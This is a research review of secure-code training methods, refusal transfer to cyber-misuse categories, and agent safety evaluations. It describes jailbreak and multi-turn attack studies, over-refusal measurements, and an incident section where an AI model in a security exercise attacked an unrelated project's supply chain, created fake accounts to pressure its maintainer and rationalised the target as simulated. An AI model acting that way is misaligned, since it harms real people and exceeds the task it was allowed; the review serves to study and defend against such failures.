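Liu and colleagues applied SafeCoder, ProSec and both stages of PurpCode to a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of successes. Contest attacks are 1,000 conversations from the Amazon contest, graded here for secure code. HumanEval+ tests ordinary programming.

| Test | Base model | SafeCoder | ProSec | Rule learning | Rule learning, then reinforcement learning |
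|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval secure coding | 64.9 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| CodeLMSec | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| CWEval | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Contest attacks | 47.9 | 67.9 | 58.0 | 59.1 | 79.3 |
| CyberSecEval false refusal | 90.1 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 97.9 |
| XSCode | 83.9 | 51.1 | 96.3 | 84.7 | 97.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 |

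SafeCoder almost matches the full PurpCode recipe on CodeLMSec but answers only about a quarter of the harmless requests. Liu and colleagues conclude that its safety comes largely from refusing. That is surprising, because SafeCoder's security examples contain programs and no refusals. The study's judge also counts an irrelevant reply as a failure to answer, and the fall on HumanEval+ suggests that this training run damaged the model more generally. Whatever the cause, the CodeLMSec score makes SafeCoder look better than it is. On CWEval, where the code has to work, it passed about 5 tasks and the base model passed about 12.

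ProSec is a stronger method to compare against. Rule learning alone does slightly better than ProSec on CodeLMSec and the contest attacks but worse on CyberSecEval, CWEval and XSCode. These results give no clear reason to prefer explicit rules to preference training on code. The full recipe does better than ProSec in every row except CWEval, where ProSec is ahead by one task. ProSec also gave more help with cyberattacks.

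### What each stage of PurpCode contributes

Liu and colleagues put their written rules, which list disallowed and allowed content, in the system prompt of every model they tested, including the base model. The "base model" column therefore gives results for rules in the prompt alone, and the "rule learning" column gives results for the same prompt plus training.

This comparison still doesn't isolate the difference between putting rules in the prompt and using them in training. The lists include instructions to avoid CWE weaknesses but don't explain any of them, while the model that wrote the training replies received detailed hints about each weakness. Liu and colleagues also published no results without the lists, so it is unclear how much the lists helped the base model. PurpCode had an advantage over SafeCoder and ProSec because, unlike them, it had trained with almost the same system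 prompt.

The 32-billion-parameter model went through the same stages.

| Test | Base model | Rule learning | Rule learning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval secure coding | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| CodeLMSec | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| CWEval | 40.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| Contest attacks | 45.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| CyberSecEval false refusal | 84.4 | 62.5 | 92.7 |
| XSTest | 95.2 | 93.2 | 98.0 |

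Rule learning made this model's code more secure, but the model answered about 164 fewer of the 750 harmless requests in the false-refusal set. It gave a safe reply to 19 more of the 1,000 MITRE requests, though the base model already did so for 98% of them. Refusals hardly changed on XSTest, which uses alarming words in harmless requests on general subjects, so the model mainly became more likely to refuse requests about security. The smaller model showed no such drop in harmless requests answered, so the rules alone don't explain it.

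Reinforcement learning reversed the drop and made the code even more secure. It produced more than half of the smaller model's gain on each of the three tests that check only security, including 20 of the 31 points on the contest attacks. For the larger model, it produced about three-quarters of the gain on CyberSecEval's secure-coding test, but only 14 of the 32 points on the contest attacks and 23 of the 66 on CodeLMSec. The model gets no coding hints at this stage, so PurpCode's results depend heavily on practice as well as on rules. Liu and colleagues published no scores for reinforcement learning without rule learning, and did not test whether examples without written rules could have prepared the model equally well.

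### A retest that requires working code

*SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, includes its own comparison on all 119 CWEval tasks, which cover five languages, and 392 BaxBench tasks. In each BaxBench task, a model writes the server side of a complete web application, which is then attacked. The table gives the results for 14-billion-parameter models based on Qwen2.5.

| Model | CWEval: works | CWEval: works and is secure | BaxBench: works and is secure |
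|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.9% | 41.2% | 3.8% |
| Base with a security instruction | 68.1% | 42.9% | 5.1% |
| SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 8.4% |
| PurpCode after reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 30.3% | 4.6% |

On CWEval, PurpCode produced 36 secure, working programs, compared with 49 for the base model, because fewer of its programs worked. The secure share of working programs was almost the same, at 59.0% for PurpCode and 59.8% for the base model. SafeCoder kept most of its ability to write working code and passed 33 tasks on BaxBench, compared with 18 for PurpCode and 15 for the base model.

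These results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, in whose experiment SafeCoder badly damaged the model and PurpCode did slightly better than the base model on CWEval. SafeCoder's differing results suggest that its effect depends heavily on how a team carries out the training. Liu and colleagues had help from Xu with ProSec but name no such help with SafeCoder. PurpCode may have done poorly here because its developers concentrated on Python, and because Patir and colleagues used the benchmarks' default settings, which may have left out the system prompt that PurpCode was trained with. If PurpCode works well only with that prompt, it is less useful than its original scores suggest.

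Patir and colleagues also tested whether the models knew the rules. They wrote 6,382 questions about 456 secure-coding rules, covering what each rule requires, why it matters, and how and when to apply it. On the rules from OWASP, the base model scored 95.5% and PurpCode 93.7%. Training on rules did not improve PurpCode's understanding of them, at least on this test. The base model already understood most of the rules but often failed to use them when writing code.

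### Complete systems in the Amazon contest

The Amazon Nova AI Challenge, held in the first half of 2025, compared whole systems. Five university teams built coding assistants from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which Amazon had made for the contest, and five other teams built programs to attack those assistants. In each of three tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations of at most five requests each with every defender. The attackers had no access to the model's weights and did not know which team they were facing. Defenders could add filters and some hand-coded rules, but the core model had to write a reply each time.

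Amazon's formula multiplies the defence rate by the fourth power of utility, which cut one system's score from 87.1 to 27.06. Even small losses of utility lowered scores considerably. If a new filter reduced utility from 100% to 95%, a team with a defence rate of 70% would have to raise that rate to 86% to keep the same score. By the third tournament, every defender's utility was above 95%.

All five teams trained on synthetic data, and most also used code or classifiers outside the core model. The table follows Sahai and colleagues, who organised the contest.

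| Team | Training | Checks outside the core model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PurpCorn-PLAN (Illinois) | Reasoning about written rules, reinforcement learning | Simple text rules on requests and replies | Winner |
| AlquistCoder (Czech Technical University) | Supervised examples, preference pairs | Classifiers for requests and replies | Second |
| LionCoder (Columbia) | Examples with reasoning, a separate repair model | A guard on replies, flaw detectors written by a language model | Finalist |
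| Purpl3pwn3rs (Carnegie Mellon) | Examples with reasoning, reinforcement learning for a repair model | Request classifier, pattern matching to fix missed flaws | Finalist |
| HokieTokie (Virginia Tech) | Supervised examples, preference pairs, two specialised models | None described | Not in the final |

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the Illinois team's win. AIC FEE CTU, the Czech university's AI centre, reported AlquistCoder's second place in *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals* and listed the four finalists in *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*.

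The winning team, from Illinois, taught its model explicit rules, which fits Liu and colleagues' argument. But its system also included reinforcement learning and hand-coded text rules, such as a check for a marker that opens the user's turn. All four finalists had some kind of check outside the core model, so the result could equally support adding filters. With only five teams, neither pattern is strong evidence.

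The final ranking depended on expert judgement as well as the tournament formula. After a last round of automated attacks, eight experts attacked the systems by hand, judged their usefulness and chose the winners. Amazon anonymised the tournament tables, so outsiders cannot match each team's design to its earlier scores. Rankings also changed sharply between tournaments, which Sahai and colleagues attribute to defenders training on attacks from previous rounds. Losing gave a team more examples of successful attacks to learn from.

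Technical reliability also affected the rankings. In the third tournament, the third-placed defender produced unsafe replies in 131 of its 1,000 conversations, fewer than the leader's 146. It ranked lower because another 119 sessions, which failed for technical reasons, also counted against it.

Training on past attacks seems to have helped more with malicious requests than with secure coding. Across all defenders, attackers obtained malicious help in 587 of 5,000 conversations in the first tournament and 178 in the third. Conversations with vulnerable code rose slightly, from 967 to 1,039. Part of the shift occurred because attackers focused more on vulnerable code as their other attacks stopped working.

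### Differences besides the rules

SafeCoder, ProSec and PurpCode differ in almost every part of their training.

| | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of flaws | Fixes on GitHub | Tasks based on CWE definitions | Public flaws, older datasets and rule documentation |
| Security data | About 1,500 examples | About 10,000 examples | 20,000 requests, then 86,000 in reinforcement learning |
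| Training method | Supervised, with a penalty for flawed code | Preference training | Supervised, then reinforcement learning |
| Check on the code | CodeQL | Static analyser from earlier CyberSecEval work | CodeGuru |
| Malicious requests | No | No | Yes |
| Use of written rules | None in the examples | To create tasks and repair code | To write replies, and in the system prompt |

The larger dataset or the reinforcement learning could explain PurpCode's lead even if the rules had no effect. SafeCoder may also have an advantage on CodeLMSec, and PurpCode on CyberSecEval, because each method uses the same analyser as that test.

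A fair experiment would change only the rules. Researchers could have a model write one set of training replies with the rules in its prompt and another set without them, then train one copy of a model on each set. Both sets would use the same requests, number of replies and grader. None of these comparisons does that. Changing only the rules is much easier when they stay in the prompt, and several studies have done so.

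### Experiments that change only the rules

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) reports the largest effect. Andročec wrote 100 specifications for web applications and had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, build each one twice. The two requests were identical except that one included a paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph named specific measures, such as database queries that keep user input separate from commands, and the password-protection methods bcrypt and Argon2.

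Security scanners reported about 35% fewer problems per application when the agents had the paragraph of rules, and the effect was similar for both agents. Serious problems in the agents' own code fell by nearly half. The rules also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages that the applications declared, often because an agent had added logins to a program that had no users, so the number of serious warnings about outside packages rose. Andročec did not confirm that attackers could exploit any of the reported problems.

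*Broken by Default* (2026) found a much smaller effect. Its researchers told five models to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow, a type of arithmetic error. On 50 tasks, the average share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and flaws in memory allocation hardly changed.

Differences in what was counted and in the instructions may help explain why the two results differ. Andročec counted problems, while *Broken by Default* counted programs with a flaw. An application that goes from 20 problems to 13 has about a third fewer problems, but it still counts as a program with a flaw. Andročec's paragraph also specified how to prevent common web flaws, whereas "follow best practices" leaves the model to choose the measures. Peng and colleagues also found that a rule worked better when it named the safe replacement.

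The effect of written rules also depends on the model. In Patir and colleagues' tests, a security instruction raised the share of secure, working programs on CWEval by 1.7 points for Qwen2.5 and by 11.8 points for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a stronger coding model. *RealSec-bench* (2026), which uses tasks from real software projects, reports mixed effects. Written guidelines raised the share of secure, working code from 4.76% to 8.57% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 6.67% to 9.52% for GPT-4.1. But the share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code that worked, secure or not, fell from 16.19% to 9.52%. The percentages fit a set of 105 tasks, so the gains amount to four tasks for DeepSeek-V3 and three for GPT-4.1.

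Reasonable security advice can break a program. In Patir and colleagues' test of repeated self-criticism, where a model reviews and revises its own code, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini replaced the requested encryption method with a stronger one, and the code that had to decrypt the result no longer worked.

Short rules can work better than long ones. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a system that predicts which weaknesses a task is likely to produce, then puts only their CWE numbers and names in the prompt. That was often enough for the model to write secure code. Adding a large amount of security text made the results worse, apparently because the model had more trouble picking out the relevant guidance. This fits Patir and colleagues' finding that models have learned many rules they fail to apply.

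*RESCUE* (2025) describes a system that looks up security guidance for each task and adds it to the prompt along with examples of secure code. When the researchers removed the written guidelines but kept the examples, the model produced less code that was both secure and working, so the guidelines helped in a way that the examples alone did not.

In the other experiment, Xu and colleagues trained separate copies of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on equal amounts of SafeCoder and ProSec data, using the same preference method. The original model wrote vulnerable code in 40.8% of cases. The figure fell to 33.1% with SafeCoder's examples from GitHub and 28.9% with ProSec's examples from CWE definitions. Written rules therefore seem useful for deciding which examples to create, even when the model never trains on the rules themselves. But the datasets differ in another important way, since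 ProSec's examples contain code that the model wrote and repaired itself, while SafeCoder's contain other people's code.

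## Transfer to other kinds of cyber misuse

No training set covers every attack, so a policy also has to work on requests unlike those in the model's training data. Researchers call this transfer, and it can be partial. A model that learns to write safer Python may also write safer Java but still help with a phishing campaign.

### Other programming languages

Liu and colleagues built PurpCode's security training around Python, but the model's code became safer in every language on CyberSecEval's secure-coding test. This would not have happened if the model had only memorised which Python functions to avoid. The share of secure programs rose from 48.5% to 83.0% in Java, but only from 56.4% to 66.1% in C. The share of insecure programs therefore fell by about two-thirds in Java and about a fifth in C.

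Much of this gap probably comes from what the rules cover. A rule against putting user input straight into a database query applies in both Java and Python. But many C flaws involve memory, which Python manages automatically, so rules and examples drawn from Python code rarely cover them.

However, the test doesn't check whether programs work, and PurpCode did worse than its base model when Patir and colleagues required working code. The Java result is therefore good evidence that the model avoids more flaws, but weaker evidence that it writes better Java overall.

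### From secure coding to malicious requests

Training a model to write secure code can make it more willing to help attackers. For each 14-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues compared, the table gives the percentage of replies to malicious requests that were safe.

| Model | CyberSecEval MITRE | Contest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| SafeCoder | 99.5 | 96.4 |
| ProSec | 82.5 | 96.7 |
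| PurpCode after rule learning | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| PurpCode after reinforcement learning | 96.2 | 96.8 |

After ProSec's training, the model gave malicious help in response to 175 of 1,000 MITRE requests, up from 9. ProSec's data contains no malicious requests, and its preferred replies all contain code. The model may have learned that writing code is always the right response.

The contest attacks show no such decline, perhaps because attackers in the last tournament mostly sought vulnerable code. A developer who tested ProSec only on those attacks would have missed the decline.

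PurpCode did train on malicious requests, yet this version gave malicious help 38 times after reinforcement learning, compared with 9 for the base model. Liu and colleagues attribute the worse result to randomness. Chance variation in the replies probably doesn't explain it, because a gap of 29 would be more than four standard deviations if both models had the same underlying failure rate. Variation between training runs is more plausible. A copy trained with a different sampling method scored 99.2%, as did the 32-billion-parameter model.

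A policy can also fail to carry over from explanations to programs. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, cite their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models, which refused almost all requests for harmful information but complied more often with matching requests for harmful code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Most policies are meant to be stricter about code than about information.

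### Disguises and longer conversations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether PurpCode-32B would still refuse disguised malicious requests. The table gives the percentage of attempts that each model resisted.

| Form of the request | PurpCode-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.8 | 95.7 | 91.8 |
| Stock disguises (three sets) | 93.9–99.6 | 95.6–99.6 | 77.3–96.3 |
| Disguises found by automated search (two methods) | 95.5–95.7 | Not tested | 14.1–74.5 |
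| Multi-turn conversation | 87.8 | 95.1 | 70.1 |

PurpCode's lowest score on single messages was 93.9%, against disguises from a toolkit that the researchers had also used to create training data. It scored between 95.5% and 99.6% against three single-message methods that the researchers do not list among their training methods. The model therefore seems to have learned more than how to recognise particular disguises.

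PurpCode's resistance carried over less well to conversations. Its failure rate rose from 0.2% on plain requests to 12.2% on the multi-turn test, while Sonnet 4's rose only from 4.3% to 4.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because their reinforcement learning used only single messages. They did not also train a version on conversations, so this explanation is untested.

The multi-turn test may be difficult mainly because the attacker adapts, writing each new message in response to the model's last reply, rather than because of the number of messages. The contest attacks were also conversations, but they were taken from past matches, and PurpCode-32B gave safe replies to 98.2% of them, compared with 91.8% for Sonnet 4.

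*MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025), from the Illinois group that built PurpCode, studied conversations that split a malicious programming task into as many as five harmless-looking steps. Models refused these conversations less often than single malicious messages, by 54.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 45.0 for GPT-4o and 37.5 for Claude Haiku.

The opening requests in such a conversation may be ones that honest programmers make every day, so a model that refuses them will also refuse ordinary work. Zhou and colleagues therefore label each message by how suspicious the conversation has become by that point, and argue that a model should refuse only once the malicious purpose is evident.

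### Different categories of attack

A model may refuse to write ransomware but help someone overload a server. *CySecBench* (2025), an early attempt to cover the range of attacks, contains 12,662 requests for attack code in ten categories, including malware, intrusion, web attacks and attacks on cryptography. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks on commercial models differed dramatically between these categories, which a single overall score would not show.

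Whether a model refuses depends on the form of a request as well as its category. *RMCBench* (2024) tested eleven models on 473 requests. On average, they refused 40.36% of requests that described malicious code in words, but only 11.52% of requests to complete or translate malicious code that the user supplied. The overall refusal rate was 28.71%, which implies that about 60% of the requests were descriptions. With equal numbers of each kind, the overall rate would have been 25.9%.

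Models refused even fewer requests in CIRCLE, one of the thirteen test collections that Young and Moody reviewed. CIRCLE tests whether models that can run code will comply with requests to use up a machine's processor time, memory or disk space. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of these requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. The developers may have trained these models to recognise attacks on other people's computers without considering attacks on the machine that runs the code.

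These results show that models handle some categories better than others, but not why. A model may do badly on a category because its training left that category out, or because the requests are harder to recognise. To measure transfer, researchers have to leave a category out of training on purpose.

### Leaving out logic bombs

Zhou and colleagues did this with MOCHA, their collection of requests covering 13 types of malware. They left out every request for a logic bomb, malicious code that stays inactive until a set date or event. They chose this category because its definition was the least similar in meaning to the others, as measured by a program.

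They then fine-tuned nine open-weight models on 10,084 examples from the other twelve categories, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table shows the percentage of malicious requests refused before and after training, with 200 requests in each test.

| Model | Known categories, before | Known categories, after | Logic bombs, before | Logic bombs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
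| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 | 88.5 | 38.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.0 | 62.5 | 26.0 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 55.0 | 16.0 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 5.0 | 42.0 | 2.5 | 28.0 |
| Average of all nine models | 27.5 | 55.2 | 17.1 | 40.0 |

The average refusal rate rose by about 28 percentage points on the known categories and 23 on logic bombs, so most of the improvement carried over. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the rise was larger on logic bombs, partly because the model had more room to improve there. Training still removed a larger share of its failures on the known categories (71%) than on logic bombs (53%).

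An instruction in the system prompt had less effect. It raised the 14-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 38.0% to 49.5% for logic bomb requests and from 60.0% to 63.0% for the known categories. It made almost no difference to the DeepSeek models, which seldom refused anything. An instruction to be careful appears to help only if the model can already identify some of the requests it should refuse.

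There are two reasons to be cautious about the logic-bomb result. The same process generated the training and test requests, so the two sets differ in the type of malware but not in writing style. The experiment also didn't measure whether the models became more likely to refuse legitimate security work. Zhou and colleagues did test ordinary programming, where Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's average score fell only from 80.1% to 79.3%, but those problems have nothing to do with security. A model that had learned to refuse anything resembling malware would do well on both the logic-bomb test and the programming test.

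A system administrator might ask for a script that closes a contractor's account on the day the contract ends. Like a logic bomb, the script waits for a date and then removes something. If the model also began refusing this request, some of its apparent transfer would be over-refusal.

### Tests on other researchers' requests

Testing on requests from other sources helps check whether the results depend on writing style. Zhou and colleagues tested the same nine models on four public collections, and refusals rose on all four. On RMCBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's refusal rate rose from 66.4% to 90.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 12.9% to 39.5%.

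These improvements are substantial, but the published averages overstate them. Zhou and colleagues report average rises of 28.1 points on RMCBench and 32.4 on a collection called MaliciousGPT, whereas their results for the nine models average 21.8 and 25.2. The published figures match the totals divided by seven instead of nine.

Most of RMCBench's categories also appear in MOCHA, including worms, spyware, ransomware and rootkits. The test therefore shows that the training works on prompts written by other people, but it is weaker evidence that the training works on new kinds of attack. RMCBench also includes phishing and network attacks, which are not among MOCHA's types of malware. Separate results for those would be more informative.

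PurpCode can't be tested for transfer in the same way. Liu and colleagues took training requests from both CySecBench and RMCBench, and their data includes requests from all ten CySecBench categories. Even if they kept the test requests separate, a high score on either collection would not show how PurpCode handles a category it has never seen.

Young and Moody combined the categories from all thirteen collections into a list of 22 and found that the collections barely cover attacks on firmware, hardware, internet-connected devices and software supply chains. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim already trusts.

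Refusal is also the wrong defence against some harms. In Scam2Prompt, another of the collections, programmers' requests look innocent, but models answered between 12.7% and 43.8% of them with code containing links to scam websites. Training a model to recognise malicious requests won't prevent this, because the user has done nothing wrong. The model, or a filter on its replies, has to check the links.

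### From conversation to action

An agent can cause harm, for example by deleting a folder, without writing anything a chat filter would catch. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse it when they have tools. They gave five open-weight models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. In one version the model could only write a reply, while in another it could call tools that placed trades or retrieved patient records. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data.

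For each model, the researchers took the harmful requests that it had refused in chat and calculated

D = number that led to an unsafe tool call / number refused in chat.

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, which gives a D of 52%. D for the other models ranged from 10% to 29%.

Command R 7B had the lowest score, but it seldom used its tools. It called one for 11% of harmful requests, and every call was unsafe. It used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. A model that rarely uses tools will look safe on this measure even if the calls it does make are unsafe.

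Safety reminders in the system prompt narrowed the gap by very different amounts across models. They reduced D from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B.

Researchers who compare a model's behavior in chat and with tools can also mistake inability for refusal. A model asked in chat to transfer money may reply that it has no access to a bank account. If it then makes the transfer when given a tool, its policy hasn't changed, because it never objected to the request. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a chat reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly objects to the harm.

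JAWS-Bench, which Young and Moody describe, found that attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when a model worked as a coding agent as when it answered a plain request. Attacks that asked agents to complete a partly written malicious program succeeded about 71% of the time with a single file and 75% with several. This fits RMCBench's finding that models seldom refuse to continue malicious code.

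RedCode, an earlier agent test, found the opposite effect, with agents rejecting risky operations more often when the request was in code than in ordinary language. But RedCode mostly tests whether agents will carry out risky operations, whereas RMCBench tests whether models will write or translate malware. A model may easily detect a command that deletes system files but fail to identify the purpose of a half-finished program.

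### When a model calls an attack harmful and continues

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, encountered a more serious failure in July 2026. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a security exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

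In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on a software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

No user had asked for this attack, so there was no malicious request to refuse. The incident is relevant to transfer because a model that can judge an attack correctly in conversation might not apply that judgment during a long task.

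Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this at AISI by recreating the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

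With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked.

The size of this gap depends on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but small or absent for the other models.

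An explicit rule reduced attacks much more than the added facts did. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model usually obeyed this rule, although it had failed to act on evidence that implied the same rule. That attack rate would still be far too high for an agent working on live systems.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For instance, it argued that the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant proved that the maintainer was a planted character, although many real programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but their evidence is indirect because they lacked details of the training.

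### Eight models in 100 new scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, and the main reason given in the runs where it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
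| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or limits of the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or limits of the exercise |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or limits of the exercise |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or limits of the exercise |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or limits of the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mainly reasoned that it would not work. So a more capable model with GPT-5.5's policy might well attack. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

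Suspicion of being in a behavioural test was much more common in the later Claude models than in Mythos 5, so the later models' low rates may also reflect more caution than they would show in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's output stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attacks may not predict what it would do to a real target.

AISI ran every model with its cyber classifiers switched off, so the results describe the models' trained behaviour. The products customers use may block some of these actions. The results also come from security exercises, where the assigned task is to attack computers, so the rates may not apply to an agent doing routine programming.

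### Why high scores can hide differences

Zhou and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5-Coder models, and all five refused all 36 requests for code in AdvBench, a widely used collection of malicious requests. On MOCHA, the smallest model refused only 8.3% of requests and the largest refused 49.0%. The models scored the same on AdvBench because the malicious purpose of its requests is so explicit that even a weak model refuses them.

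Small tests make this worse. If a model refuses all 36 requests, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. An agent that receives thousands of requests a day would fail often at that rate.

A test on which most models score near 100% can still detect a decline, as the MITRE test did for ProSec, whose base model scored 99.1%. But such a test can't detect much improvement, which is why Liu and colleagues call for harder ones.

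Grading is another weakness. None of the thirteen collections that Young and Moody reviewed reports Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of how far several raters agree beyond chance, for its refusal labels. But one of them, MalwareBench, compared LLM judges with human experts on 300 replies. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B about 69%. A five-point difference between two models means little if the judge is wrong that often, especially if it makes more mistakes on one model's style of reply.

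### What a sound transfer test needs

A better experiment would train several copies of one model, leaving a different category of attack out of each copy's training data. One copy might see no phishing requests and another no denial-of-service requests. The researchers would also have to search the remaining data for requests similar to the missing category, since a request for a password-stealing website could teach a model about phishing even if it had another label.

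Suppose a model refuses a share a of phishing requests before training, b after training without phishing, and c after training that includes it. The share of the possible improvement that transfers is

T = (b − a) / (c − a).

MOCHA reports a and b for logic bombs but not c. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a is 38% and b is 71%. T would be 65% if training on logic bombs had raised refusals to 88.5%, the model's score on the known categories, and 89% if it had raised them only to 75%. Determining which estimate is closer would require a copy of the model trained on every category.

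As in training, each harmful request needs a legitimate counterpart from the same category. For phishing, this could be a request for a mock email for staff training, with the employer's approval stated in the system prompt. If the model began refusing both more often, it would have learned to avoid the subject without learning the policy.

The researchers should then repeat the requests as conversations and as agent tasks, with the tools each task requires. They should record whether the model objected, lacked the ability or tried and failed, because AISI's results show that these cases can turn out very differently as models improve. Testing with and without the product's filters would distinguish the model's learned behavior from the effect of the filters.

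Researchers could test whether written rules transfer better than examples alone by training one model with rules and one without, leaving the same category of attack out of both training sets, and comparing the models on that category. Neither PurpCode nor MOCHA makes this comparison, because PurpCode's training leaves out no category of attack and MOCHA's experiment has no version trained on written rules.
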